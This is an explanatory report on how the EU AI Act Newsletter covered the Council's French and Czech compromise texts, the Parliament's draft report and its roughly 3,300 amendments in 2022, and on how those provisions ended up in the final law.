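# The EU AI Act Newsletter in 2022: how it covered the Council presidencies and the Parliament's amendments

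## The newsletter, its publisher and the procedure it followed

The EU AI Act Newsletter is a fortnightly digest of news and commentary about the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Risto Uuk started it in early 2022 as a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies and was lobbying on the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Throughout 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the directly elected European Parliament each worked on changes to the proposal. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own in 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

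### Author and publisher

FLI set up in Brussels in 2021 by hiring Uuk and Mark Brakel. On 31 January 2022, while advertising for a third colleague, they took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. They said FLI's two priorities in Europe were to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" and to regulate lethal autonomous weapons. Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, led the advocacy in Brussels and the national capitals. Uuk, who held the research post, had previously worked on a World Economic Forum project about the economic future of AI and done research on trustworthy AI for the Commission.

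In a team of two, there was little separation between research and advocacy. In a February 2022 column for the news site Euractiv, Uuk joined Amnesty International and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, in calling for changes to the Act's ban on manipulative AI. According to *FLI February 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), Uuk wanted the ban to extend beyond "subliminal techniques" and to cover harm to society as well as to individuals. Directly below that item, FLI invited readers to subscribe to "Risto's EU AI Act newsletter".

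FLI also runs a website called EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which is older than the newsletter. Uuk's earliest dated page there is from 27 August 2021, and Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, described the site as recently launched. Future of Life Institute's *About us* gives the site's purpose as providing "up-to-date developments and analyses" of the proposed law, the same phrase that opens the newsletter. The page names FLI as the publisher and gives its number in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions. It also describes FLI's first European priority more mildly than the forum post did, as promoting "the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". The page is later than the post, so the milder wording may reflect the passing of time as much as a different audience.

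On 3 May 2022, *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) recommended the *EU AI Act Newsletter* to anyone trying to keep up with the Act, especially now that the journalist Melissa Heikkilä had stopped writing *AI: Decoded*, POLITICO's newsletter on AI policy. FLI was offering her readers a replacement for a reporter's digest while itself lobbying on the law. Gilgallon reported that *AI: Decoded* had run a feature the previous autumn on FLI's calls to ban all AI manipulation and to treat large language models as high-risk.

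### What the Commission had proposed

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into four tiers by their intended use, and set heavier duties for the uses it treated as more dangerous.

Article 5 of the proposal banned a short list of practices outright because they posed, in the words of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Towards an EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, "a clear threat to the safety, livelihoods and rights of people". It banned systems that manipulate people subliminally, or exploit the weaknesses of groups such as children, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also banned social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by the police in public places.

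A system could fall into the next tier, high-risk, in two ways. Under Article 6, it was high-risk if it was a product that already needed an outside inspection under EU law, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It was also high-risk if an annex listed its use, and the listed uses included hiring, grading students, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. The provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, could sell a high-risk system only after meeting requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A conformity assessment had to confirm that the system met these requirements, and in many cases the provider could carry out the assessment itself.

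The proposal required only transparency for a third group of systems. People had to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, when a system was detecting their emotions or categorising them by biometric traits, and when a picture or recording was a deepfake. A system could be subject to both these duties and the high-risk ones. All other AI, which the Commission expected to be the great majority, had no new obligations, though the proposal encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

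Because the tiers depend on use, they fit systems with many uses badly. FLI raised this problem early. In *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, Eryk (2021) pointed out that the proposal would regulate an AI that assesses students' performance, but not the same AI if it made biased recommendations in teaching materials. FLI wanted a risk assessment of the whole system.

The proposal also provided for a European Artificial Intelligence Board, with one representative per country. According to the World Economic Forum's *The European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act, explained* (2023), the board would issue opinions, guide national authorities and see that they applied the law uniformly.

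### How a proposal becomes law

*The EU's draft regulation on artificial intelligence (part 1)* (Yordanova, 2021) notes that the Commission based its proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article lets the EU harmonise national rules to support the single market. The Council and the Parliament must both approve the same text of such a law, and each first works out its own position.

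In the Council, a working party of officials from every member state does the detailed work. For the AI Act this was the working party on telecommunications. The country holding the presidency, which rotates every six months, chairs the meetings and drafts the texts. France held it from January to June 2022 and Czechia from July to December. The presidency circulates a redraft, called a compromise text, the national delegations object or suggest wording, and the presidency revises the text again. The Council of the EU (2022) recorded nine such meetings on the Act between 18 January and 17 May 2022, plus one on 7 April with experts in justice and home affairs. The working party worked through the Act in blocks of articles. On 28 April, Agence Europe reported, it examined France's latest text on Articles 30 to 39 and 59 to 62, which covered matters such as the reporting of serious incidents.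 Five weeks earlier, France had asked for written comments on Articles 40 to 55a.

Once the presidency thinks it has enough support, it sends the text to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and then to a meeting of ministers. If the ministers approve the text before the Parliament has adopted its own position, it becomes a "general approach", which is the Council's opening position for negotiations and has no legal force outside them.

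The Parliament's work on the AI Act started in two committees that led jointly, IMCO (internal market) and LIBE (civil liberties). Each named a rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position. IMCO chose Brando Benifei and LIBE chose Dragoș Tudorache. Co-rapporteurs write a draft report, and other members propose amendments to it. The political groups then negotiate compromise amendments, each of which replaces many competing ones. The committees vote first, followed by the plenary, the full assembly of members.

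The trilogues begin only after that. In these closed meetings, negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a final text, with the presidency again speaking for the Council. In a July 2023 issue, the Future of Life Institute described how Spain, which had just taken over the presidency, prepared for a session on 18 July. Spain sent the other governments a paper setting out options on the disputed points. On the definition of AI, for instance, they could keep the Council's wording, move towards the Parliament's, or wait for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that was revising its own definition.

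In September 2022, Euroconsumers' *What's next for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act?* (2022) reported that the Council and the Parliament were still finalising their positions. The newsletter therefore spent its first year following two separate drafts of one law. The order of the Council presidencies also mattered to FLI as a lobbyist. In the forum thread of January 2022, its team said that work in Czechia and Sweden was "definitely important" because those countries would follow France in the presidency.

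### Issue 19 as an example

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) covers 29 November to 12 December 2022, when the ministers adopted the general approach. It opens with a one-sentence welcome, followed by two parts, "Legislative Process" and "Analyses". Each item is a one-paragraph summary.

The first part has two items. One goes through the general approach point by point, opening with much the same words as the Council's press release of 6 December, *Council of EU* (2022), and ending with the next step, waiting for the Parliament. The other covers the Commission's draft request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for technical standards on matters such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. Under the proposal, a provider that followed the official standards could presume that its system met the corresponding legal requirements,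 so the standards would determine much of what those requirements meant in practice. Uuk reports the Commission's reasons for the request (fundamental rights, a level playing field, help for small firms) and adds none of his own.

"Analyses" summarises six outside documents with quite different aims for the law. Access Now, a digital rights group, had circulated a joint statement on migration, calling on the EU to ban some uses, such as predictive systems that help authorities to stop migrants on their way, to put more border technology on the high-risk list, and to make authorities publish assessments of the effect on fundamental rights. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, by contrast, proposed edits to narrow Article 6. It argued that the article would cover smartphones, connected household devices and even boats whose built-in AI had no safety-critical function, which would raise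 prices for consumers and businesses.

The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, backed a plan to replace the proposed board with an AI Office with its own staff and budget, citing the EU's cybersecurity agency as a precedent. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported on an event it had held about general purpose AI, meaning systems with many different uses. Speakers argued that the Act followed a product-safety model poorly suited to such systems, and that the duties should fall on whichever companies in the supply chain could best meet them.

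The last two documents were neutral. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum of the two governments, had published a roadmap towards shared terms and standards for AI risk. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI auditing, had explained the three levels of fines, which rose to €30 million or 6% of annual turnover for breaking a ban.

Uuk's own opinion is hard to find. He attributes nearly every claim to its source, with phrases such as "they argue", "they state" and "the authors propose". There are two exceptions. He introduces the Center for Data Innovation's analysis as "showing" that the draft would over-classify products, which implies that the analysis is right, and in the Mozilla item he states a claim about biased training data as fact. The first exception favours lighter regulation and the second heavier, so haste is a more likely explanation than bias.

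The choice of documents could also slant the newsletter, and this is harder to check. General purpose AI was FLI's main cause. Jones (2022) wrote in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* that FLI had pressed for its inclusion since the first draft. The Mozilla item is the longest of the six, but the summary of the general approach gives the same subject one neutral sentence, and the issue includes no FLI document. One did appear in the July 2023 issue, where Uuk introduced his employer as "the Future of Life Institute (where I work)" and followed its position with that of the German AI Association, which asked for lighter duties. Two issues are a small sample, but both seem written to attract readers on all sides of the debate.

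### The starting date and the growth since

The first issue probably appeared in the first weeks of February 2022, a date inferred from what FLI published around that time. Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) covers Uuk's work on the Act without mentioning a newsletter. When he and Brakel listed their European work on 31 January, they included the website but no newsletter. By 18 February, FLI was inviting people to subscribe.

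The issue numbers suggest a later start. Counting back 18 fortnights from 29 November, when the period covered by issue 19 begins, gives 22 March 2022. Perhaps Uuk opened subscriptions some weeks before he had anything to send. If he had already published by 18 February, he must have missed at least three fortnights before December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter* reached number 92 on 15 December 2025, about five issues short of a strict fortnightly count from number 19. Missing three issues in ten months would be a much higher rate than missing five in the next three years, so the March date remains quite possible.

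The newsletter's start date affects how much of the French presidency it covered. If the first issue looked back no further than 22 March, it would have missed four of the nine working party meetings (18 January, 10 and 22 February, and 10 March). It would also have missed, by a day, the parliamentary hearing of 21 March at which FLI's president, Max Tegmark, spoke about the Act, which *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) called FLI's debut at the European Parliament. If coverage started in February, the gap is only about a month. Either way, the newsletter probably did not cover January, and the Council's own documents are the better record of how the French presidency began.

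The newsletter has since gained a large readership for such a narrow subject. FLI and others have at various times put its subscribers at over 40,000. The figure is over 45,000 in Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk* and over 50,000, the latest count, in Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk*. FLI's February and April 2022 newsletters included no subscriber count, so the size of the early readership is unknown. On the companion website, the publisher describes the newsletter as "the go-to resource for EU policymakers".

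*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, still used the two-part layout, but "Developments" had replaced "Legislative Process" and there was also an audio version. Uuk is now FLI's Head of European Policy and Research. According to his FLI profile, he leads the newsletter and helped shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI.

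## The Council's texts under France and Czechia

Three presidencies redrafted the AI Act before ministers approved it. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, redrafted only Articles 1 to 7 and three annexes, including the definition of AI and the list of high-risk uses. France worked through the rest, and Czechia then revised the whole text.

The Council marked many of these drafts LIMITE, meaning they were for governments and EU institutions, not the public. Outsiders depended on people who obtained copies, such as Kai Zenner, head of office for Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament. Zenner collected the documents of all three institutions, and FLI copied his collection to its website, artificialintelligenceact.eu. The site's *Documents* page lists the French and Czech texts by date.

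### France's redraft

France released its first block, Articles 8 to 15 on the requirements for high-risk systems, on 13 January. Articles 16 to 29, on the duties of providers, users and others, followed on 3 February. By 6 May France had covered every article up to 85, and on 15 June it produced a consolidated version.

In the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022), dated 16 May, France presented its changes as a balance between fundamental rights and growth. Most of the changes affecting companies made their duties lighter or clearer. Providers would have to manage only the risks that arose from developing a system and that they could realistically address. France loosened the requirements for data quality and for small firms' technical documents, and exempted the smallest firms from setting up a quality management system. It also acknowledged that the requirements can conflict. For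 example, collecting less personal data protects privacy but may leave a developer without the data to check whether its system treats groups fairly.

Several companies may help make one AI product, and the Commission's proposal had left some doubt about who was responsible for what. France added rules on cooperation between providers and users, and clarified when another company in the supply chain must take over the provider's duties.

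On technical standards, France wanted more control over the Commission and the standards bodies. According to Agence Europe's *French Presidency of EU Council wants to strengthen role*, the Commission would have to request standards that were consistent and easy to implement, and the bodies would have to show what they had done to meet the Commission's objectives. If the Commission found the standards inadequate, it could write its own "common specifications", though only after consulting the AI Board. France also added independent experts to the Board, alongside the national representatives, and gave it a say on changes to the lists of AI techniques and high-risk uses.

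The text on fines came in early May. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable* reports a ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms, half the top rate of 6%. A tier below the top rate, of €20 million or 4%, covered other failures by companies and by notified bodies, the inspectors that governments designate. France also proposed that the law apply 36 months after its entry into force instead of 24, because several governments wanted more time to prepare.

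The progress report ended with the disputes that France was passing on. Some governments still found the definition of AI too broad to separate AI from ordinary software, and feared that the high-risk category would include harmless systems. Some doubted that enforcement would work if left mostly to national authorities. Others wanted to limit the Commission's power to update the law's annexes, or asked what exactly the exclusion for national security covered. On policing, some governments asked for stricter bans and others for fewer limits on police use. A few had wanted a separate law or chapter for the police and migration authorities, but the vast majority preferred one set of rules. France also left open how the Act would fit with existing law, especially the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

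### The Czech texts and their numbering

Czechia circulated an options paper two weeks before its presidency began, and its first full draft a month later.

| Date in 2022 | Text or decision | Label on FLI's website |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Options paper | Options Paper |
| 15 July | First full Czech redraft | 1st Proposal |
| 16 September | Further redraft | 2nd Proposal |
| 23 September | Further redraft | 3rd Proposal |
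| 19 October | Further redraft | 4th Proposal |
| 3 November | Near-final text for the working party | Draft for Coreper |
| 11 November | Text for the ambassadors | Draft General Approach |
| 18 November | Coreper clears the text | |
| 25 November | Text for the ministers | General Approach |
| 6 December | Ministers adopt it | |

The draft numbers in the last column can differ from the Council's. FLI lists the July draft as the "1st Proposal", but the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) is headed "Presidency second compromise text" because the Council counted the Slovenian and French work together as the first. It is safer to identify a draft by its date or Council document number, which is 11124/22 for the July text.

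The reported date of adoption also varies. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* gives 18 November, but that was when the ambassadors met to discuss the general approach, and the ministers still had to adopt it.

The July draft took up most of the disputes on France's list. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* describes how Czechia responded to concerns about weak national authorities by strengthening the AI Board. But it replaced the independent experts France had added with a permanent subgroup for outside expertise. The draft would exempt military, defence and national security activities from the law's obligations. Delegations had until 2 September to comment.

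### Narrowing the definition of AI

The Commission had defined AI as software built with any technique on a list in an annex. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. Much ordinary software uses statistics or search, so the governments' complaint had some merit.

Czechia's July text kept the basic concepts of the OECD's definition but limited AI to two kinds of methods. In machine learning, a system adjusts itself to data instead of following step-by-step instructions. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, it draws conclusions from facts and relationships, usually encoded by human experts. A new sentence in the recitals, the explanatory preamble of an EU law, excluded systems that only execute rules written by people.

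This narrowed the law less than it might seem, because the July recitals give statistical techniques, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as data comes in) and search and optimisation as examples of machine learning. Much of the third group was therefore still covered. A credit-scoring model fitted to past borrowers' data would probably still fall under the law, but a payroll program that applies fixed formulas would not.

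Under Czechia's text, the Commission would also lose its power to amend the definition's list of techniques by delegated act, which changes parts of the law itself. It could still specify the techniques through implementing acts, which a committee of national officials votes on before the Commission adopts them. A summary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, confirms that the ministers kept both the narrower definition and the Commission's power to specify it further.

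In its written comments on the July text, one delegation accepted the two families of methods but also raised points outside the main dispute. It wanted the law to set up a "legal and cybersecurity framework" and to define an "AI system or platform". The final law contains neither phrase.

### Filtering the high-risk list

The Commission's proposal would have treated every system intended for a listed use as high-risk, however small its part in the decision. Under the July text, classification also depended on how much the system's output mattered to the person taking the decision and how immediately it took effect. A system whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision would not be high-risk. A tool that puts job applications into a common format might therefore be excluded, but one that ranks the applicants would still be high-risk.

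A later redraft, recorded in another Council table of comments, added a condition about risk. A listed system would be high-risk if its output was more than accessory and might therefore lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The redraft also gave the Commission one year from the law's entry into force to specify, by implementing act, when an output was purely accessory. The text ministers adopted, Council document 14954/22, made a listed system high-risk unless its output was purely accessory and so unlikely to lead to such a risk.

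This test is difficult because it depends on how people use the output. A provider may sell a score as one input among many, but a busy official may follow it every time. The promised implementing act could have dealt with such cases, and it would have come in time if the law had started to apply only after two or three years. But in December 2022, governments were agreeing to an exemption before the Commission had set its limits.

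Czechia also adjusted the list. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, the Council hotly debated which insurance uses to include. The early November draft limited the high-risk insurance uses to life and health insurance, according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a digest from the German internet industry association eco.

### Police powers and Germany's reservations

France's text had already given the police several exceptions. In an urgent case, they could use a high-risk system first and apply for authorisation during or after its use. They did not have to tell people about emotion recognition where the law allowed it in a criminal investigation, and they could enter less information in the EU's database of high-risk systems. Czechia kept the emergency rule, but in November it added a requirement, which eco also reported, that the police discard the results if the authority later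 refused authorisation.

Germany's position on policing was the least clear. Its governing parties had promised in their coalition treaty that EU law would rule out biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places. But in its comments on the July text, the German government (2022) reserved its view because it was still discussing the subject internally. On 8 November, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces* (2022), an open letter on behalf of 24 civil society organisations, called on the government to keep the promise.

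Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act biometrics use* describes documents that Germany submitted and the news site Euractiv saw. In them, Germany wanted to ban live biometric identification in public but allow it on recorded material. Germany was stricter than the Council in other respects. It wanted to stop authorities from using AI polygraphs and emotion recognition, and to ban systems that replace a judge in assessing whether someone will commit or repeat a crime. The Council had instead listed such risk assessments as high-risk.

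*The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*, a critique carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, gives a less flattering account. It cites a report in Tagesspiegel Background, a German policy briefing, that Germany had asked for looser requirements in policing, migration, asylum and border control. Soon afterwards, the Czech text of 19 October included exceptions from the transparency rules in those fields. This does not prove that Germany caused the change, since France had made similar exceptions in the spring. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can want to forbid a few police tools and reduce the paperwork for the rest.

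Germany still voted for the text. In the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022), attached to the ministers' papers, it supported the general approach but saw "some need for improvements". It asked for its written comments of 8 November to be taken up in the negotiations with the Parliament.

### The general approach in issue 19

The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022) records the ministers' "unanimous support for the objectives and approach" of the Czech proposal. Ivan Bartoš, the Czech minister for digitalisation, spoke of a "delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights.

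WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), from an American law firm, described the text as broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's proposal. A week earlier, BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, had praised the definition and the high-risk changes but was "still gravely troubled" by the overall direction.

Uuk's summary follows the Council's press release closely, and what it reports is mostly accurate. It covers the narrower definition, the extension of the social scoring ban to private companies, the exclusion of military and national security uses, the stronger AI Board with its subgroup, the lower caps on small firms' fines and the new rules on real-world testing.

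Uuk condensed one point so much that it is misleading. He wrote that the text increased transparency for high-risk systems, "including through a registry", which suggests that the registry was new. The Commission had already proposed an EU database. According to the Council's press release, the Council added a duty on certain public bodies that use high-risk systems to register in it as well.

The summary's largest omission is the high-risk filter. Uuk skipped the press release's sections on how the law classifies systems as high-risk and what requirements they must meet. Subscribers did not learn from the summary that some systems on the high-risk list would be exempt from the high-risk duties, or that the Council had made those duties less burdensome. The same issue included the Center for Data Innovation's complaint about over-classification, but that complaint concerned regulated products,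 which the Council's filter did not cover.

Uuk also left out the exceptions for the police. The press release explained them mainly by the need to keep operational data confidential and did not mention emergency use without prior authorisation, which readers could find only in the legal text. Germany's statement is also missing from the newsletter, the press release and the Council's published account of the meeting. The statement named no topics, so it was reasonable to leave it out of a one-paragraph summary, but it would have been useful to subscribers who wanted to know where the Council might give way in the trilogues.

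### The two provisions in the final law, and when it applies

The general approach continued to limit what the Council could accept. According to a Council note, the presidency was still checking draft compromises against it in late 2023, although governments had by then revised the mandate on some points.

The definition in the 2024 law omits the two families of methods. Article 3 describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, which is close to the OECD's wording. The Czech limits moved to the recitals, which name machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make inference possible. The recitals also exclude systems based on rules that only people have defined, in nearly the same words as in July 2022. The European Commission's *AI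 Act* now refers companies to separate guidelines on the definition.

The final Act kept the filter but dropped the phrase "purely accessory". In 2023 the Council of the EU combined its approach with the Parliament's, so that listed systems were high-risk by default but a provider could assess for itself whether an exception applied. The final Article 6(3) has four exceptions, including those for systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only improve the result of work a person has already finished. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. These conditions are easier to check than the Council's phrase, but the company that benefits from an exception is still the first to judge whether it applies. The Irish law firm William Fry writes in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the Commission's draft guidelines treat the exceptions with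 "appropriate restraint".

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The 2024 law set them to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission then proposed to simplify the Act, and the European Parliament (2026) approved the text agreed with the Council on 16 June 2026. The European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. These dates are 40 and 48 months after the Act entered into force in August 2024, compared with the 36 months France proposed in 2022.

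Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The same regulation narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance. The Center for Data Innovation had made much the same argument in the analysis that Uuk summarised in December 2022.

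The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. Uuk had reported the draft request for these standards in issue 19. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

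## The Parliament's draft report and its thousands of amendments

The Parliament's co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, published their first changes to the AI Act while France was still chairing the Council. The European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022), dated 20 April, proposed 309 amendments to the Commission's text. The co-rapporteurs wrote that it contained the points on which they "could easily agree".

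### What the co-rapporteurs proposed

Co-rapporteurs Benifei and Tudorache wanted to ban predictive policing because they considered it a breach of the presumption of innocence. Police use these systems to assess how likely a person is to commit a crime, and the Commission had listed them as high-risk. The co-rapporteurs moved them to Article 5, the list of banned practices.

The co-rapporteurs also lengthened the high-risk list. They deleted the Commission's exemption for credit-scoring systems that small providers put into service for their own use. They added systems that decide who is eligible for health or life insurance, sort emergency patients by urgency, influence voters, count ballots or shape children's development. Their additions also covered AI that writes text that could pass as human work, so a program that produced news articles or novels with little human input would have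 needed a conformity assessment.

The Commission's planned database would have listed high-risk systems but not the authorities using them. Benifei and Tudorache proposed requiring public authorities to register each use, with its purpose and a summary of a fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines how the system might affect people's rights. But civil society groups soon pointed out that the draft included no duty to carry out the assessment. Perhaps the two were still negotiating that duty, since Benifei told the committees on 11 May that he would ask for one.

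On enforcement, the co-rapporteurs gave people a right to complain to a national authority and let the Commission step in when an infringement affected three or more countries. In *The Draft Report for the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the PwC partner Philipp Rosenauer noted that they also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. They helped companies by softening the Commission's requirement that training data be free of errors, which would now apply only to "the best extent possible".

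### The gap on biometric recognition

Benifei and Tudorache left the proposed ban on live biometric identification by the police unchanged, including all its exceptions. *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, by the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, called this a missed opportunity.

The co-rapporteurs did not explain the omission. They had included only what they could easily agree on, so they had probably not settled this question. That fits the debate of 11 May, when several members of Benifei's group, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), said they would table amendments to ban biometric recognition in public spaces, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. By the summer, Tudorache's liberal group, Renew Europe, was also backing a complete ban, so any disagreement between the two men either ended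 quickly or did not extend to Renew.

### Reactions from both sides

Rights groups and the technology industry both welcomed the draft, perhaps because it did not address the hardest question. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published on 22 April, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) praised the co-rapporteurs for seeking legal clarity without unreasonably burdening businesses. It still wanted a narrower definition of AI, fewer blanket bans and a clear method for deciding what counts as high-risk.

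The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022) announced on 5 May that the Parliament had embraced its recommendations. The announcement was premature because neither committee had voted on the draft, but ICCL still had reason to be pleased. The co-rapporteurs had removed "human-defined" from the definition of AI, so that it covered systems that set their own objectives, and had given the Commission power to reverse-engineer AI systems during investigations. ICCL wanted national authorities to have the same power, and warned that the draft ignored the risks of several AI systems interacting.

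The most detailed response was a joint statement, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*. It compared the draft with nine recommendations that 123 organisations had signed in November 2021. The groups approved of the right to complain, the public-sector register and the decision to keep the definition broad. They also liked a change that would let the Commission add whole new areas to the high-risk list. The Commission's own proposal would only have let it add uses within the existing eight areas.

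On policing, the groups mainly objected that the new ban covered predictions about people but arguably not about places. Software that sends patrols to particular neighbourhoods can repeat the bias in past police records, and the groups argued that it casts suspicion on whole communities. They also wanted bans on biometric identification in public places by anyone, whether live or from recordings, and on AI polygraphs and risk profiling in migration. Other demands included a right to an explanation of individual decisions and a duty on private companies to register their use of high-risk systems.

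The groups also warned in their statement that if the law left its requirements vague, private bodies that set technical standards might decide questions about fundamental rights. The co-rapporteurs had asked for balanced representation of interests in standard-setting, but the groups wanted the law itself to settle the political questions first.

### Counting the amendments

Members of the two committees originally had until 18 May to propose amendments. Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) reported on 21 June that the deadline had moved to 1 June and that there were more than 3,300 amendments. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*, which covered a debate on 30 June, put the number at "some 3,000".

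The numbering suggests that both figures are right. The co-rapporteurs' amendments are numbered 1 to 309, and the other members' start at 310. Parltrack, a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists number 3,311 among the amendments of Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). That amendment concerns Annex IX, the last part of the Act, so few amendments can have come after it. The other members therefore tabled about 3,000 amendments, and the co-rapporteurs' 309 bring the total to about 3,300.

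There were fewer distinct ideas than amendments. Voss's amendments 3,032 and 3,033, for example, both delete the same medical devices regulation from the same list.

The European Parliament's official minutes, published in Danish as *Protokol* (2022), list nine documents of amendments for the debate on 30 June but not the total number of amendments. The committees had scheduled two hours for the meeting and finished in 59 minutes. The political groups' negotiators had to do most of the work in separate meetings.

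### How the groups divided

In CEPA's *Europe's Artificial Intelligence Debate Heats Up*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi described the main divisions. Parties left of centre wanted a broad definition of AI that would not become outdated. The EPP preferred the OECD's definition, which it hoped would help democracies agree on common rules. Voss's amendments went further and deleted every technique except machine learning from the Commission's list.

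The EPP wanted to remove credit scoring from the high-risk list altogether, although the co-rapporteurs had just made its coverage stricter. It also wanted providers to assess for themselves whether their systems posed a significant risk, an idea close to the self-assessment in the final Article 6(3). The Greens instead wanted to expand the list to include systems that recommend media content, handle payments or collect debts.

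Bertuzzi expected a majority to support banning biometric recognition, with Renew, S&D and the Greens all opposed to the Commission's exceptions for cases such as terrorist attacks and missing persons. Most members thought the Greens' wider demands, including bans on emotion recognition and all automated monitoring of human behaviour, went too far.

Groups on both the left and the right wanted stronger enforcement at European level, though the Greens wanted the most. On fines, liberals and conservatives proposed lower amounts, while the centre-left wanted higher ones.

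### The other committees

The committees on the environment, industry, transport, culture and legal affairs also gave opinions. Their amendments had separate numbers and were in addition to the 3,300.

Voss wrote the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), dated 12 September, while also working on the Act as a member of LIBE. He spoke in both roles at the June debate. His committee proposed general principles for AI, and Burges Salmon's *EU AI Act proposed amendments by the EU Committee on Legal Affairs* quotes a clause requiring standards bodies to take these principles into account when writing standards for high-risk systems. Voss's draft also included a right to complain, but ICCL noted that it covered only data protection breaches.

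Eva Maydell of the EPP prepared a draft opinion for the industry committee (European Parliament, 2022), which FLI hosts on its website. She wanted the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI to have a larger role and the AI Board to monitor market trends. In June, members of the culture committee asked for exam-assessment systems to be classed as high-risk, although the Commission's list already covered systems that assess students.

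### How a compromise absorbed the amendments

IAPP's *European Parliament co-rapporteurs circulate compromise amendments for AI Act* (2022) reported that by the end of September, Benifei and Tudorache were sending compromise amendments to the other groups. One would have extended the law to AI systems in the metaverse (large shared virtual worlds).

Negotiators worked through the Act in batches. The eighth batch, a European Parliament document dated 21 October, includes a new version of Article 70, which covers the confidentiality of information that companies give to the authorities. The negotiators sorted 24 amendments into three groups.

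| Outcome | Co-rapporteurs' amendments | Other amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the new text | 271 to 276 | 2795, 2796, 2798, 2799, 2802, 2803, 2806, 2807, 2809, 2810, 2811 |
| Fell | None | 2800, 2801, 2804, 2805, Legal Affairs 152 |
| Parked | None | 2797, 2808 |

The compromise text included the covered amendments, at least in part. The fallen amendments would lapse if the committees adopted the compromise. The negotiators set the parked amendments aside, usually because they depended on another unfinished debate.

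The negotiators merged amendments 2802, 2803 and 2807, for example, into a new clause that required authorities to request only the data they strictly needed and to delete it once they no longer needed it. Those amendments came from the EPP, Renew and the European Conservatives and Reformists, a group to the right of the EPP. The document also lists amendment 2798, from Renew, as covered, but attributes no specific wording to it. The Greens got nothing into this version, because one of their two amendments fell and the negotiators put the other on hold.

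The same batch shows a trade on fines. The maximum fine for using a banned practice rose from €30 million or 6% of turnover to €40 million or 7%, as the left wanted, while the maximum for most other breaches fell from €20 million or 4% to €10 million or 2%.

By the time of the committee vote, a single compromise could replace many amendments. A draft voting list from May 2023 shows that well over 100 would fall if members adopted the compromise on Articles 1 and 2, which set out the law's purpose and scope (European Parliament, 2023).

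### From AI Board to AI Office

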